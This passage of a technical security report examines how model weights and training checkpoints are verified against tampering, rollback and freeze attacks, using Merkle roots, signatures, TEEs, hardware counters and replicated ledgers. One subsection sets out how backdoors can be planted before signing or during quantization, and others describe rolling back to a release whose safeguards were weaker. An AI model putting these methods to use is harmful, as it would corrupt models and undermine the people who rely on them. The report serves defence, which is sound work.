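3. When the TEE starts, the operator passes the root to the kernel on the command line, the list of settings that the kernel receives at startup. The hardware includes this line in what it attests.
4. The customer's program checks the attestation and compares the root in it with the published one. From then on, the kernel can read only data that matches.

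For a public model, customers can rebuild the image and confirm the root themselves. They can't do that for a private model, but they can check that the root hasn't changed since last time, which would show that the provider hasn't quietly replaced the weights.

Tinfoil needed 13 minutes and 25 seconds to build the image for Kimi K2, a 554 GB model. At the same speed, the 800 GB example would take about 19 minutes, and this would be done once per release. Checking makes the first load from a fast disk about 80 per cent slower, but adds no delay once the weights are in GPU memory.

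Customers of the largest AI companies can't yet make such a check. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the hardware is ready for production, but Google's and Amazon's model services don't offer attested inference through their APIs, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any.

### Why the design suits serving but not training

A developer builds the tree for finished weights once, and every serving machine can use the same root. A new release may come weeks or months later, and restarting the machines with a new root is a small part of the work of releasing it.

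Training checkpoints are harder to protect this way because dm-verity does not allow writes. The developer could turn each completed checkpoint into its own read-only image, since a checkpoint does not change after it is saved. But the command line is fixed when the machine starts, so it cannot include the root of a checkpoint saved later. The machine would have to restart for every new root, and everyone who relies on the attestation would have to accept the new value.

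The kernel can instead accept any root signed by a trusted key. This avoids changing the attested settings for each checkpoint, but the kernel would also accept last week's checkpoint, because its root is signed too.

### An old release whose signature still verifies

The same weakness affects finished models. Suppose a developer releases version 1, discovers an easy way around its safeguards, and releases a corrected version 2. An attacker who controls the storage then puts back version 1 with its original signature file. The hashes match, the signer's identity is correct, and the log entry is genuine, because the developer did sign version 1. No check of this kind can detect that a version is out of date, for reasons the next section explains.

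Kliukovkin adds that the attacker could substitute a different model signed by the same identity. The KServe proposal therefore requires the expected model name and, where available, the version, but it leaves protection against old versions as an open question.

An expiry date would limit how long the attack works. The short life of a Sigstore certificate does not help, because its signatures are meant to stay valid after it expires. The developer has to sign the expiry date too, and OMS allows additional fields. If signatures lasted 30 days and the developer stopped renewing version 1 in March, the attacker could use it until sometime in April. The developer would also have to sign version 2 again every month. That takes little computation, because the list of hashes has not changed, but a missed renewal would stop every machine from loading a good model. The machines also need a clock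 that the attacker can't set back.

Revocation can work faster. The developer publishes a list of withdrawn releases, and each machine checks it before loading a model. An attacker who controls the network can block the list or supply an old copy. The operator must then either load the model without a current list, which lets the attack succeed, or refuse to load it, which means any failure of the list server causes an outage. Revoking the signing key is simpler but would also invalidate version 2 if the same key signed both versions. Sigstore uses short-lived certificates to avoid the need for revocation, so an operator who wants to withdraw one release has to maintain a separate list.

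With a pinned root, the operator writes the exact root of version 2 into each machine's configuration, as Modelwrap does on the kernel command line. Version 1 then fails verification immediately, without a clock or list. However, the operator has to update every machine for each release, and again to return to an older version in an emergency. The configuration also has to be protected, because an attacker who can restore January's configuration along with January's weights can get version 1 accepted.

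### A stolen signing key

Someone who steals a long-lived private key can sign any weights, and users can't tell these signatures from the developer's. A signature alone also has no trustworthy date, so even after the developer discovers the theft, users can't tell which signatures predate it unless they have some other record. The developer has to replace the key, re-sign every current release and get the new public key to all users.

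With Sigstore there is no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the developer's account or the training job's identity can obtain a valid certificate and use it to make a signature that verifies. Unlike the theft of a long-lived key, this attack leaves a public record of both the certificate and the signature. A developer who watches the logs can notice a signing event that nobody at the company started, and the timestamps show which signatures came before the break-in.

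Sigstore does not monitor the certificate log for its users, and it warns that misuse may go unnoticed if nobody monitors it. Even with monitoring, machines may load a forged model before anyone reacts. Clusters with no internet connection can't use the public service, so they need either a private copy of it or ordinary keys.

### Weights that were poisoned before signing

If an attacker plants a backdoor during training, the developer signs the backdoored weights, and the signature then protects them from any change. Google's promise about signed models applies only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. Something similar happened to the software company SolarWinds in 2020, when intruders inserted code into its product before the company signed it. CoSAI mentions the incident as an example of leaked signing keys, but it is a better example of a compromise before signing.

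CoSAI advises developers to sign a model at the end of training, since an insider could alter the weights before publication, and to sign it again when they publish. If the two signed lists of hashes differ, someone changed the model in between. Signing at the end of training does not protect against poisoned training data or a compromised training program.

Quantized copies give attackers another opportunity. As Liu and Tsai note, someone who adds a backdoor during conversion can sign the result, and the signature will be as valid as an honest person's. Repeating the conversion would expose that backdoor, but not one that the attacker had prepared in the full-precision weights, because an honest conversion of those weights produces the same harmful file. This is true even if the prepared backdoor takes effect only after rounding.

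A developer can also sign statements about the model, such as what data and process were used to make it or how it scored on a test. The signature doesn't show that these statements are true. They are more useful after someone finds a fault, because investigators can use them to trace which datasets and earlier models it may have come from.

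## Freshness: why a valid root may belong to an old checkpoint

Training checkpoints have the same weakness as an old release whose signature still verifies. A run that saves its state at steps 50,000 and 51,000 produces two checkpoints, each with a correct root. If an attacker replaces the newer checkpoint with the older one, a program that checks it against the older root finds no difference. The program detects the attack only if it uses the root from step 51,000.

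### Four premises behind a root check

Anyone who relies on a Merkle root to show that stored data is current assumes four things:

1. Nobody can change the data without changing its root.
2. The program that loads the data recomputes the root and compares it with a reference root.
3. The attacker cannot alter the reference.
4. The reference is the newest root.

The first three premises establish integrity, and the fourth adds freshness. Below, D is the data the storage returns, R is the reference, and V(k) is the k-th version the developer saved.

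```
root(D) = R                the comparison succeeds
R = root(V(k))             R is the unaltered root of some version k
therefore D = V(k)         integrity

k is the newest version
therefore D = V(newest)    freshness
```

The first conclusion holds for any version k, including one from last month. The hash function and the tree ensure the first premise, and the loading program ensures the second. The other two premises depend on where the developer keeps the reference and who updates it.

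The tree cannot establish the fourth premise because a root depends only on the data. If a developer withdraws version 2 and releases version 1 again as version 3, versions 1 and 3 have the same root. Adding a leaf with the version number would give them different roots, but a program would still need to get the current version number from outside the tree.

With a Merkle tree, a program only needs to check that the 32-byte root is current to establish that a 5.6 TB checkpoint is current. But unlike a reference for integrity, which a developer can write down once, a reference for freshness has to change at every save. That may mean every few months for finished weights and many times a day for a training run.

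Giantsidi, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) built a file system for programs that run in TEEs. Their paper, *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing*, formally defines integrity and freshness. A file system provides integrity if every read follows from preceding updates. It provides freshness if every read follows from *all* preceding updates, including those it had committed before the last restart. Loading the checkpoint from step 50,000 after the save at step 51,000 satisfies integrity but violates freshness.

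The table applies the four premises to the cases that the rest of this section works through.

| What the attacker does | Reference that the program uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces one shard with an older copy | One root over all shards | Detected, even if the reference is out of date |
| Combines new weights with old optimizer state | One root over both | Detected |
| Combines new weights with old optimizer state | A separately signed root for each | Missed |
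| Restores the whole disk | A root on the same disk | Missed |
| Crashes the machine, then restores the whole disk | A root that was only in memory | Missed |
| Gives an old version to a new machine | A root that arrives with the data | Missed |
| Withholds the newest version | The root of the version already in use | Missed |

### Rollback, detection and resistance

*ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that protects the disks of virtual machines in TEEs. It defines a rollback attack as one that modifies disk reads so that they reflect only a prefix of past operations, meaning the operations up to some point and none after it. If a run has saved checkpoints at steps 49,000, 50,000 and 51,000, a disk that returns the step-50,000 checkpoint as the latest reflects only the first two saves.

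They also distinguish online attacks, which happen while the program is running, from offline ones. The program can detect an online attack by checking what it reads against data in its memory. In an offline attack, the attacker crashes the machine, which clears the memory, and then replaces the contents of the disk. After the restart, the program cannot tell the attack from an ordinary crash. Their example is a program that allows ten guesses at a PIN and counts them in a file. An attacker who repeatedly crashes the machine and restores the file gets unlimited guesses.

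Large training runs give an attacker many opportunities for this. The Llama 3 run mentioned earlier stopped nearly nine times a day. An attacker could wait for the next stop, and the restart would not look suspicious.

Chu and colleagues define two levels of protection. An application is rollback-detecting if it always detects rollback attacks. It may have lost its data and be unable to continue, but it never runs on stale data. An application is rollback-resistant if, after an attack, it always recovers to a state it could have reached without the attack.

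A Merkle tree with a current root can only detect tampering or rollback. Nobody can rebuild a checkpoint from the 32-byte root, so resisting these attacks requires a second copy of the data that the attacker cannot destroy, which is another 5.6 TB in the running example. Without that copy, the attacker can still stop the run. The file system built by Giantsidi and colleagues refuses to start from a state that doesn't match. Its owner may then restore an authenticated backup and lose recent work.

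The definitions also need a rule for work that was in progress when the machine stopped. If a run crashes at step 51,900 and no checkpoint later than step 51,000 exists, restarting from step 51,000 is correct. An attacker who caused the crash has made the developer lose 900 steps, but has not carried out a rollback attack. Similarly, if the PIN program fails to force its counter onto the disk before it answers, an attacker can crash the machine at the right moment and gain a guess without altering the disk. Chu and colleagues say that rollback resistance does not protect a program against this mistake.

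A crash in the middle of a save is harder to classify. In *The Design and Implementation of a Verified File System*, Song, Mamouras and colleagues (2020) give a machine-checked proof that their file system detects tampering. The file system keeps two roots in trusted storage, one for the last stable state and one for writes still under way, because an honest disk could be in either state after a crash. A malicious disk can therefore pretend to have crashed and force a return to the last stable state. Song and colleagues accept this limitation because nobody could distinguish the attack from a real crash.

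Some systems gain speed by allowing a wider gap between the latest state and the oldest state that passes the freshness check. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026), which describes a storage system for virtual machines in TEEs, lists model weights and checkpoints among the data that a cloud provider must not be able to roll back silently. The system groups updates into batches called epochs and reports each epoch to a trusted service. A crash can lose one epoch of updates, or two in the faster mode, but any older state fails the check.

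In practice, the newest version is the last one whose root reached the trusted anchor. An attacker who can crash the machine at will may stop a training run from ever completing another save, but cannot make it load a checkpoint older than the last one recorded.

### One old shard among new ones

Suppose a checkpoint from step 51,000 has eight shards, and an attacker replaces the third with its copy from step 50,000. The developer never saved this combination, so its root matches neither the root from step 50,000 nor the one from step 51,000. The program detects the change whichever of those roots it uses as its reference, so the first three premises are enough to detect a mixture of versions.

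If the developer signs each shard separately, an attacker with ten saved checkpoints of eight shards can mix the shards in 100 million combinations, all with valid signatures. With one signed root per checkpoint, the attacker can only choose one of the ten original checkpoints.

Software distributors have faced the same problem. *A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examined ten package managers, the programs that install and update software on systems such as Linux. Portage had a separate signed file for each package, so an attacker who ran a download server could offer any combination of old versions. The *Security* page of The Update Framework, a widely used design for software updates, lists this as a mix-and-match attack. APT signed one file that covered the whole collection, so the attacker could only offer the collection as it stood at one moment.

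MACs on individual blocks fail for the same reason as separate signatures. *Practical Cryptographic Data Integrity Protection with Full Disk Encryption* (Brož, Patočka and Matyáš, 2018) describes adding authenticated encryption to Linux. The software treats each disk sector independently, which keeps it simple and fast. The paper explains that the software cannot detect when selected sectors are replaced with older versions unless it gives up that independence.

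Adding a version number to each MAC exposes old blocks only if the reader knows the current number for every block. The 5.6 TB checkpoint has about 1.4 billion blocks of 4 KiB, so at 8 bytes per number, the list would take up 11 GB of trusted memory.

Saving a full checkpoint writes every block, so all the blocks could share one version number, and a reader who knew that number would reject any block from an earlier save. The number would have to never repeat. The training step number doesn't qualify, because a run that goes back to step 50,000 reaches step 51,000 a second time, with different weights if anything in the training has changed. The reader would also still need a trustworthy source for the current version number. A tree is therefore not the only way to check that a checkpoint's blocks belong together, but it also works when a save changes only some of the blocks and when the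 people checking have no secret key.

### New weights with old optimizer state

*GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on faster checkpointing, describes each training step as having its own version of the weights and a matching version of the optimizer state. An attacker might leave the weights from step 51,000 in place but roll the optimizer state back to step 50,000.

If one root covers both files, the program detects the mismatch just as it detects a replaced shard. If each file has its own signed root, both signatures verify even when the files come from different steps. The program could still detect the mismatch by holding the current root of each file, but it would then have to keep two references up to date.

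The same applies to the small files. If an attacker returns only the old position in the training data, the run trains on the same 1,000 batches again. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for verifying that a claimed training run took place, covers more than the weights. Its checkpoints also contain the optimizer state and the state of the process that randomly varies the training data. At the end of each epoch, here one pass through the data, the program hashes all of that epoch's checkpoints into one tree.

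Developers can't count on noticing a mixed checkpoint from how training goes. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check whether training runs correctly. Wen and colleagues found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models. In 32 of them, the run continued without an error while the loss (the measure of the model's error) kept falling. These were ordinary bugs in many parts of training, so the count is only weak evidence of how often a bad restart goes unnoticed. But Wen and colleagues say that faults in loading and resuming checkpoints usually raise no error. They test for these faults by comparing the state after a restart, bit for bit, with the state at the save.

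*LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a system that mixes versions on purpose. To write less data, the system saves a layer of the model only when the layer has changed enough, or when its last saved copy is about 1,000 steps old. After a failure, it assembles a checkpoint from layers saved at different steps. In tests, the loss after the restart differed from that of an uninterrupted run by at most 0.54 per cent, which an engineer could easily miss on a graph of the loss.

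Sun and colleagues restored each layer with its own matching optimizer state and studied the later stages of training, when weights change slowly. Their result may not extend to weights and optimizer state from different steps. *CPR* (2020) reports a worse outcome for recommendation models, which choose what to show a user. When some machines went back to an older state and the others did not, the model's accuracy never reached that of a run without failures.

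The effect of old optimizer state probably depends on the optimizer's settings. With decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95, which are common for language models, Adam's old averages lose over 99 per cent of their influence within a hundred steps. The damage might then look like the brief disturbance that many restarts cause. An attacker with several old files could also test them on a copy of the run and pick one whose effect is hard to see.

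A Merkle tree can't reveal that shards come from different checkpoints if they were already mixed when the root was computed. *FFTrainer* (2025), a system for fast recovery from failures, notes that a failure can leave some groups of machines with a checkpoint from one iteration and others with a checkpoint from the next. It keeps two recent snapshots of the optimizer state so that the groups can agree on a version. If a program hashed the shards before the groups agreed, the root would commit to the mixture, and every later check would succeed. The program should therefore write the step number into each shard and confirm that all the numbers match before it records a root.

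### A whole disk from an earlier date

An attacker who restores the whole disk to an earlier state avoids this kind of mismatch. If the reference root is on the same disk, the attacker rolls it back too, and the third premise fails. As Brož and colleagues say, users cannot recognise such a replacement without trusted information kept elsewhere.

Signing or encrypting the root does not prevent this, because the older root is genuine too. TEEs let a program seal its state, which means encrypting it before storing it on an untrusted disk. *Chimera* (2026), a paper on recovering groups of such programs after a crash, states that sealing ensures the integrity of the state but not its freshness. It calls the missing property state continuity, which requires a program to resume in the same state as before an interruption.

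Training software may give the attacker an easier route. DeepSpeed, a common training library, writes the name of the newest checkpoint to a small text file called "latest", and by default a restarted job loads the checkpoint named there. Someone who controls the storage can edit that one line to name an older checkpoint, whose files all match that checkpoint's root. The older checkpoint passes the check if the job reads the root from the checkpoint's folder, but fails if the job already has the root from step 51,000 from a source the attacker can't reach.

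While the job is running, its memory can be that source. The job wrote the latest checkpoint, so it can keep the root and compare it with whatever the storage later returns. A crash erases the root from memory, so the job has to get it from somewhere else when it restarts.

A machine that starts for the first time has no earlier root to compare with the one it receives. The Update Framework requires a program to reject files older than those it has already seen. Under this rule, a server that has recorded version 2 will reject version 1, but a new server has no recorded version and may accept version 1. In the study by Cappos and colleagues, most package managers refused to replace a package with an older version, but replay attacks worked when a user installed a package for the first time.

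Companies that serve models often start new machines to meet rising demand or replace ones that fail. Each machine needs to get the current root from outside the storage every time it starts. The file system by Giantsidi and colleagues keeps a few hundred bytes in a separate trusted registry and fetches them after each restart.

### An attacker who only withholds the newest version

An attacker can also keep a machine out of date by blocking updates instead of returning old data. Suppose a server is running version 1 when the developer releases version 2 to fix a weakness in its safeguards. The attacker blocks the announcement and the new files. The server's data is intact, and its reference is the one the developer supplied. But the fourth premise became false when the developer released version 2, and the server never received the announcement.

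Cappos and colleagues called this a freeze attack and distinguished it from a replay attack, in which the client receives something older than what it has already seen. In a freeze attack, the client keeps receiving what it already has. A client that remembers its last version can stop replay by refusing anything older, but this doesn't stop a freeze. All ten package managers they studied were vulnerable to freeze attacks at the time.

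A program can't force an attacker to deliver an update. It can only notice that it may be missing one, and The Update Framework counts this as part of freshness. To notice, the program needs regular evidence that its version is still current, which the expiring signatures described in the previous section can provide. If the developer signed the current root every day and each signature lasted two days, an attacker could hide an update for at most two days before the server raised an alarm or stopped serving.

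The training job that writes the checkpoints tracks which is newest, so a freeze mainly affects other readers. An evaluation job, for example, may check the storage for new checkpoints and test each one as it appears. If the storage hides everything after step 50,000, the job will find nothing new to test. Its operators may assume that the training run is slow, while a fault that appeared at step 60,000 goes undetected.

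### What different papers mean by "freshness"

In papers on secure storage, "freshness" does not always include protection against rolling back a whole disk to an earlier state. Xu and colleagues define freshness as the guarantee that any read returns up-to-date data, but in their security analysis they limit it to preventing partial or online rollbacks. They call protection against offline rollback of an entire disk "irreversibility" and describe it as an extension.

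A good argument for this narrower usage is that separate names make clear which guarantee needs an extra trusted component. Software that manages a disk can detect by itself when individual blocks are replaced with old copies, but detecting that the whole disk was replaced with an old copy takes a trusted component somewhere else. The argument for the wider usage is that a user wants current data, however many blocks the attacker replaced and whether or not the machine was on at the time. Protection that ends with each restart is of limited value for a training run that restarts several times a day.

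| Source | What "freshness" covers | A whole disk restored while the machine is off |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Return of single blocks, and attacks on a running machine | Not covered; needs the irreversibility extension |
| Burke and colleagues | Replay of any data, given a root in a secure location | Covered if the root in that location survives the restart |
| Giantsidi and colleagues | All committed updates, across restarts | Covered |
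| Sommer and colleagues | All updates up to the last one reported to the trusted service | Covered up to that point |
| The Update Framework | Nothing older than what the client has seen, and awareness of withheld updates | Covered only if the client's record of what it has seen survives |

Burke and colleagues are therefore correct, under their assumptions, that Merkle trees ensure freshness. They place the root in a secure location, such as a register on the chip, and the program updates it at every write, so the third and fourth premises hold.

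Summaries can hide these differences. In a table comparing storage systems, Sommer and colleagues give check marks for freshness to the disks designed by Xu and colleagues and by Chu and colleagues, with a note that both need an external trusted store or replicas to provide it. For Xu and colleagues' disk, that means the irreversibility extension, which was switched off in the published speed tests. Anyone using such a table to choose storage for checkpoints should find out whether the version tested for speed can detect, after a restart, that the disk has been replaced with an older copy.

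## Keeping the current root out of the attacker's reach

After a restart, a program needs one small value that an attacker could not have rolled back along with the disk. This value can be the current root or a version number that identifies the current signed root. The place that stores it is called the trusted anchor.

The simplest anchor is a small database on a machine that the storage administrators can't change. The training job writes the new root there after each save and reads it back at each restart. This is enough against an attacker who controls only the storage. But if a developer rents every machine from a cloud company it doesn't trust, the company could roll back the database too. Most of the research addresses this harder case. The designs keep the value in a chip, in the memory of several machines or in a log that outsiders watch, and one of them keeps a second copy of the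 whole disk.

### A hardware counter that dates a signed root

A hardware monotonic counter is a number that a program can increase but nobody can decrease or reset. Intel provided such counters to SGX programs on some processors. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in most modern PCs, has several, and flash-memory chips that follow the eMMC standard have one in a protected area called RPMB.

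A counter holds only a number, so the program has to link that number to a root. It does this with a secret key, which is sealed so that only the same program on the same processor can recover it. Below, c is the counter's value and v is the version number in a record on the disk.

```
save:     write the checkpoint and compute its root R
          write a record (R, v = c + 1) with a MAC
          raise the counter from c to c + 1

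restart:  read c from the chip
          accept a record only if its MAC is valid and v = c
          recompute the checkpoint's root and compare it with R
```

Suppose the counter is at 103 and an attacker restores the disk from a day when the counter was at 40. The old record and the old checkpoint are genuine and match each other, but the version number is 40, so the program refuses to start.

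The program also has to authenticate the chip's answers, because an attacker who controls the operating system could otherwise intercept the request and return an old number. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024), a storage system for SGX programs, ties the counter chip to a key during setup. This also makes it possible to detect an attacker swapping in another chip that shows the right number.

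### Counter speeds and the needs of a training run

Hardware counters increment slowly. *Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) cites independent measurements of 4 to 17 increments a second for SGX counters, and reports 13 a second in its own test on a Dell server with an Intel Xeon processor. It gives a rate of about 10 a second for TPM counters. The TPM standard requires only one increment every five seconds, according to Parno, Lorch and colleagues in their paper on *Memoir*, a system for protecting the saved state of small programs.

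Counters also wear out. A training run that saves a checkpoint every ten minutes needs about 52,600 new roots a year. The table compares this rate with the speeds above and with the limits that Gregor et al. and Hartono et al. list.

| Counter | Increments possible per hour | Increments before it wears out | Lifetime at six an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX, slowest measurement | 14,400 | 1.05 million | 20 years |
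| TPM | 36,000 | 300,000 to 1.4 million | 6 to 27 years |
| RPMB flash memory | 180,000 | 4.3 billion | Over 80,000 years |

Even the slowest SGX counter is 2,400 times as fast as the run requires, and a TPM that only just met the standard would be 120 times as fast.

This holds only if the job anchors whole checkpoints. Raising a counter once for every 4 KiB block of the 5.6 TB checkpoint would take more than three years at 13 increments a second. If 8,960 GPUs each wrote one shard every ten minutes, anchoring each shard separately would require 15 increments a second, more than Gregor and colleagues got from their counter. The job should combine the shards' roots into one root and raise the counter once per checkpoint.

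### A crash between the save and the counter

A save updates both the disk and the counter, and the machine can crash between the two updates. Suppose the counter is at 102.

If the program raises the counter before writing the record, a crash between the two steps leaves the counter at 103 and the newest record at 102. Every later restart fails because, as Parno and colleagues point out, the counter will always be ahead of any state the disk can supply. The owner can therefore lose the use of an intact checkpoint even without an attacker.

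If the program writes the record before incrementing the counter, as in the protocol above, a crash between the two steps leaves record 103 on the disk while the counter is still at 102. The job can restart from checkpoint 102 and lose ten minutes of training, provided it never deletes a checkpoint until the counter has moved past it. If the program also accepted record 103, an attacker who caused a crash at this point could choose which of the two states it resumes from.

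The strict rule also lets an attacker swap one checkpoint for another with the same version number. The resumed job trains again, saves a different checkpoint as version 103 and raises the counter. There are now two valid records numbered 103, and an attacker who kept the abandoned one can return it. Both come from about the same point in the run, so the swap usually does little harm. It matters if the developer corrected something before resuming, for example by removing poisoned data. An anchor that stores the root itself avoids the problem, since the abandoned checkpoint has a different root.

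Programs that answer requests have more to lose. Take the program that allows ten guesses at a PIN. If it may repeat its last step after a crash, an attacker can submit a guess, crash the machine and then submit a different guess from the same saved state. *Memoir* allows the program to repeat a step, but only with the same input. Instead of a counter, it keeps a hash of all the requests so far in a TPM's non-volatile memory, which survives a loss of power:

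```
H(0) = 0
H(n) = Hash( H(n − 1) ‖ request n )
```

1. Ordinary software writes the latest saved state and the new request to the disk.
2. The protected program checks that the state carries the current hash, H(n − 1), and replaces the hash in the TPM with H(n).
3. It carries out the request and returns the answer with a new saved state, which carries H(n).

If the machine crashes after step 2, the disk still has the old state and the request. The program hashes the old state's H(n − 1) together with the request and compares the result with the value in the TPM. If they match, it repeats the request. A different PIN guess would give a different hash and fail this check. Because the program is deterministic, the repeated request produces the same answer, and the attacker learns nothing new.

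The TPM has to change before the program carries out the request. Otherwise, an attacker who knew that wrong guesses took longer could crash the machine when no answer came quickly and keep the old state. Parno and colleagues reject a two-phase commit, the usual way of keeping two records consistent, partly because the attacker could time the tentative step and then decide whether to let it take effect. They checked the safety of their own protocol with a machine-verified proof of 5,816 steps.

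*Memoir* added 76 milliseconds to each request, partly from writing to the TPM's non-volatile memory. That memory can handle only about 100,000 writes, so writing every second would wear it out in less than 28 hours. A faster version keeps most of the hash in a TPM register that resets at reboot, and writes to non-volatile memory only twice per boot. It needs a backup power supply because the register's contents must be saved to non-volatile memory before the machine shuts down.

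*Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) reduces the hardware write to the theoretical minimum of one flipped bit per update by counting in a Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ in only one bit. Its protocol gives the same kind of guarantee as *Memoir*: once a program has accepted an input, it either continues with that input or never advances, and a power failure cannot lock out the owner.

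For training checkpoints, it is better to write first and fall back to the last anchored version. Replaying the last request would require repeating ten minutes of training with a bit-for-bit identical result, which is hard on thousands of GPUs. An attacker could make the job repeat a step, but the job gives no answers for the attacker to collect.

Gregor and colleagues built Palæmon, a service that runs in a TEE and stores the current roots of other programs' files. Palæmon increments its hardware counter only when it starts, and updates the version number in its database to match only during an orderly shutdown, so programs can update their roots without waiting for the counter. In one test, a program updated a protected number in a file about 100,000 times as fast as the SGX counter could be incremented.

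Palæmon's drawback is that it treats every crash as an attack and will not restart afterwards. Gregor and colleagues consider this acceptable for a service on well-maintained machines that can fail over to another instance. The same rule would be useless inside the training job itself. In Meta's Llama 3 run, it would have locked the developer out nearly eight times a day.

### Fewer counter increments for programs that save constantly

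CRISP lets the operator choose how much rollback protection to give up for speed. It keeps a Merkle root of a program's files together with a counter value. When the program asks to force data onto the disk, CRISP can reply at once and group many such requests under one root and one counter increment. An attacker who acts before the increment can roll back everything in the group. With a counter that takes 20 milliseconds per write, data can stay exposed for up to 40 milliseconds, because a request may just miss one increment and have to wait for the next.

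A program for which this window is unacceptable can call a function that waits until the counter has caught up. Hartono and colleagues measured the slowdown in a program that only wrote to a disk. Without any such calls, each increment covered an average of 206 forced writes. When one write in a hundred triggered a wait, the average fell to 47 and throughput fell to 31 per cent of its previous level. A program that works on several requests at once slows down less, since only some of its threads wait.

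The optimized version of CRISP ran the MariaDB database at 83 per cent of its unprotected speed on a standard test of online sales. This version limits the counter to one increment every 100 milliseconds, so it has a longer window. The counter was simulated, with delays copied from a real chip.

Under CRISP, a program still can't restart if the machine stops after writing a new root but before raising the counter. Its operator has to set up a fresh environment. Hartono and colleagues suggest running extra copies of the service to make up for this. A training job would need only the waiting step from this design. It could save a checkpoint at full speed, wait once for the counter to rise, and only then delete the previous checkpoint.

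### A counter kept by a group of machines

A group of machines can keep a counter in memory, which is fast and does not wear out. Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) observe in *ROTE* that a single machine cannot prevent rollback efficiently, so they have the processors of several machines assist one another. When a machine saves its state, it sends the new counter value to the others. After a restart, it requests the value from them and uses the highest one it receives. Gregor and colleagues put the speed at about 500 operations a second for four servers on a local network.

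The job can't wait for every server each time, because one may be down. Suppose there are n servers, each save waits for w of them to confirm the new number, and each restart collects r answers. At least w + r − n servers take part in both. If s servers might return an old number, the job is certain to receive the latest one when

```
w + r − n > s
```

If the job needs answers from three of five servers to save and again to restart, the two groups may share only one server. If that server returns an old number, the rollback succeeds. Requiring four answers means the groups share at least three servers, so the job can tolerate two that return old numbers, but it can no longer save or restart if two servers are down. If the job attaches a MAC to each number, a dishonest server can't invent a higher one.

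Even an honest counter server can return an old number. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman stress in *TEE Is Not a Healer* that a TEE protects a program only while it runs, so a server that reloads its number from its own disk is itself vulnerable to rollback. It should get the number from the other servers instead.

*Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, describes a service that stores a ledger for each customer rather than just a number. A ledger is a list that can be changed only by adding entries. The service keeps the ledger in ordinary cloud storage, while several small programs called endorsers, each in a TEE, hold the ledger's latest entry in memory. An endorser has no command for going back to an earlier entry.

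A training job could use Nimble as follows:

1. The job writes the checkpoint to ordinary storage, along with its next version number and a signature over both.
2. It appends the root, also signed and numbered, to the ledger. A quorum of endorsers, meaning a required minimum number of them, signs a receipt.
3. After a restart, the job sends a fresh random number. The endorsers sign this number together with the latest entry, so nobody can reuse an old reply.
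4. The job loads the checkpoint from storage and compares its root with the one in the ledger.

A crash between the first two steps leaves the storage one version ahead of the ledger. The restarted job detects this from the version numbers and completes the missing append. If an attacker hides the newer checkpoint, the job resumes from the older one and later appends a different root at that position. The hidden checkpoint then fails the comparison in step 4, so two records with the same number cannot both pass.

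Angel and colleagues measured about 50,000 requests a second, each taking under 3 milliseconds, with the ledger in memory. With the ledger stored in Microsoft's Azure Tables, reads were equally fast, but writes fell to about 3,000 a second and took 30 milliseconds each. Both speeds are far higher than six roots an hour require. For a training run, it is more useful that a cloud company can replace endorsers during the run and that Angel and colleagues formally proved the core protocol safe.

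The clients of a service can also detect a rollback by combining what they remember of their earlier dealings with it. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, 2017) describes this approach. Similarly, an evaluation job that has already tested version 103 could report a rollback if the storage later offered version 102 as the newest.

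### A second copy of the disk

Every anchor described so far can detect a rollback, but the developer may still have lost the newest data. Chu and colleagues built ROLLBACCINE to recover that data as well. This software layer sits beneath the file system, so programs need no changes. It encrypts, hashes and numbers each write, then sends it to a backup machine that also runs in a TEE.

Waiting for the backup after every write would be slow, so ROLLBACCINE waits only at the few writes that file systems already mark as having to survive a crash. Even a normal disk may lose the others. The backup confirms a marked write only after it has received all the earlier writes. The hashes stay in the memory of both machines. For a 600 GB disk they take 2.4 GB, or 9.6 MB if the system moves the lowest two levels of its Merkle tree to the disk.

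After a crash, the restarted machine finds the most up-to-date surviving machine, copies its hashes and checks the whole local disk against them. It replaces any block that does not match. Chu and colleagues tested this by overwriting 100 MB of a 600 GB disk. Copying the hashes took 11 seconds, and checking the disk took about 395 seconds.

They measured the overhead on Azure machines with 16 virtual processors, AMD SEV-SNP and a 10-gigabit network, using one backup:

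| Workload | Change compared with an unprotected disk |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL database, simulated sales | 15% lower throughput, 19% higher latency |
| Hadoop file system | At most 5% lower throughput |
| Web server | About the same |
| Mail server | 71% lower throughput, 2.7 times the latency |

The mail server forces data onto the disk every fourth operation, so it spends much of its time waiting for the backup. For write operations, ROLLBACCINE was also 208 times as fast as a version of the Hadoop file system that used Nimble. In that comparison, Nimble recorded every write separately. The version built by Nimble's developers records writes in groups of 100, which is faster but leaves the latest ones open to rollback.

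A training job differs from all of these workloads. It writes terabytes in long stretches and forces them onto the disk once at the end, so network bandwidth matters more than the waiting. Copying a 5.6 TB checkpoint over one 10-gigabit link would take 75 minutes, which is too long if the next save comes in ten. If 1,000 machines each copied their own 5.6 GB over a separate link, it would take about five seconds. The developer would also have to pay for the second copy. If a job already keeps its checkpoints in two independent places, it can get most of the benefit from an anchored root by trying the other copy when the first one fails the check.

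### A log that outsiders watch

A developer can also publish each root in a public log like Rekor, which holds signatures on finished models. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* (2025) describes witnesses, independent parties who check that the log has only grown and then countersign the root of the log's own Merkle tree. A reader who requires these countersignatures is protected if the log's operator tries to show different logs to different readers.

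An inclusion proof shows only that a checkpoint's root is in the log, which is also true of old checkpoints. To find the last entry for its run, the restarting job must either read every entry since the last one it can trust or use a log that belongs to this run alone. At six roots an hour, a 30-day run adds only 4,320 entries.

An attacker who controls the network could also show the job yesterday's log with its countersignatures. The job can require a countersignature that is at most, say, 15 minutes old, but then it needs a clock that the attacker can't set back. Nimble uses a fresh random number instead, so it doesn't need a clock.

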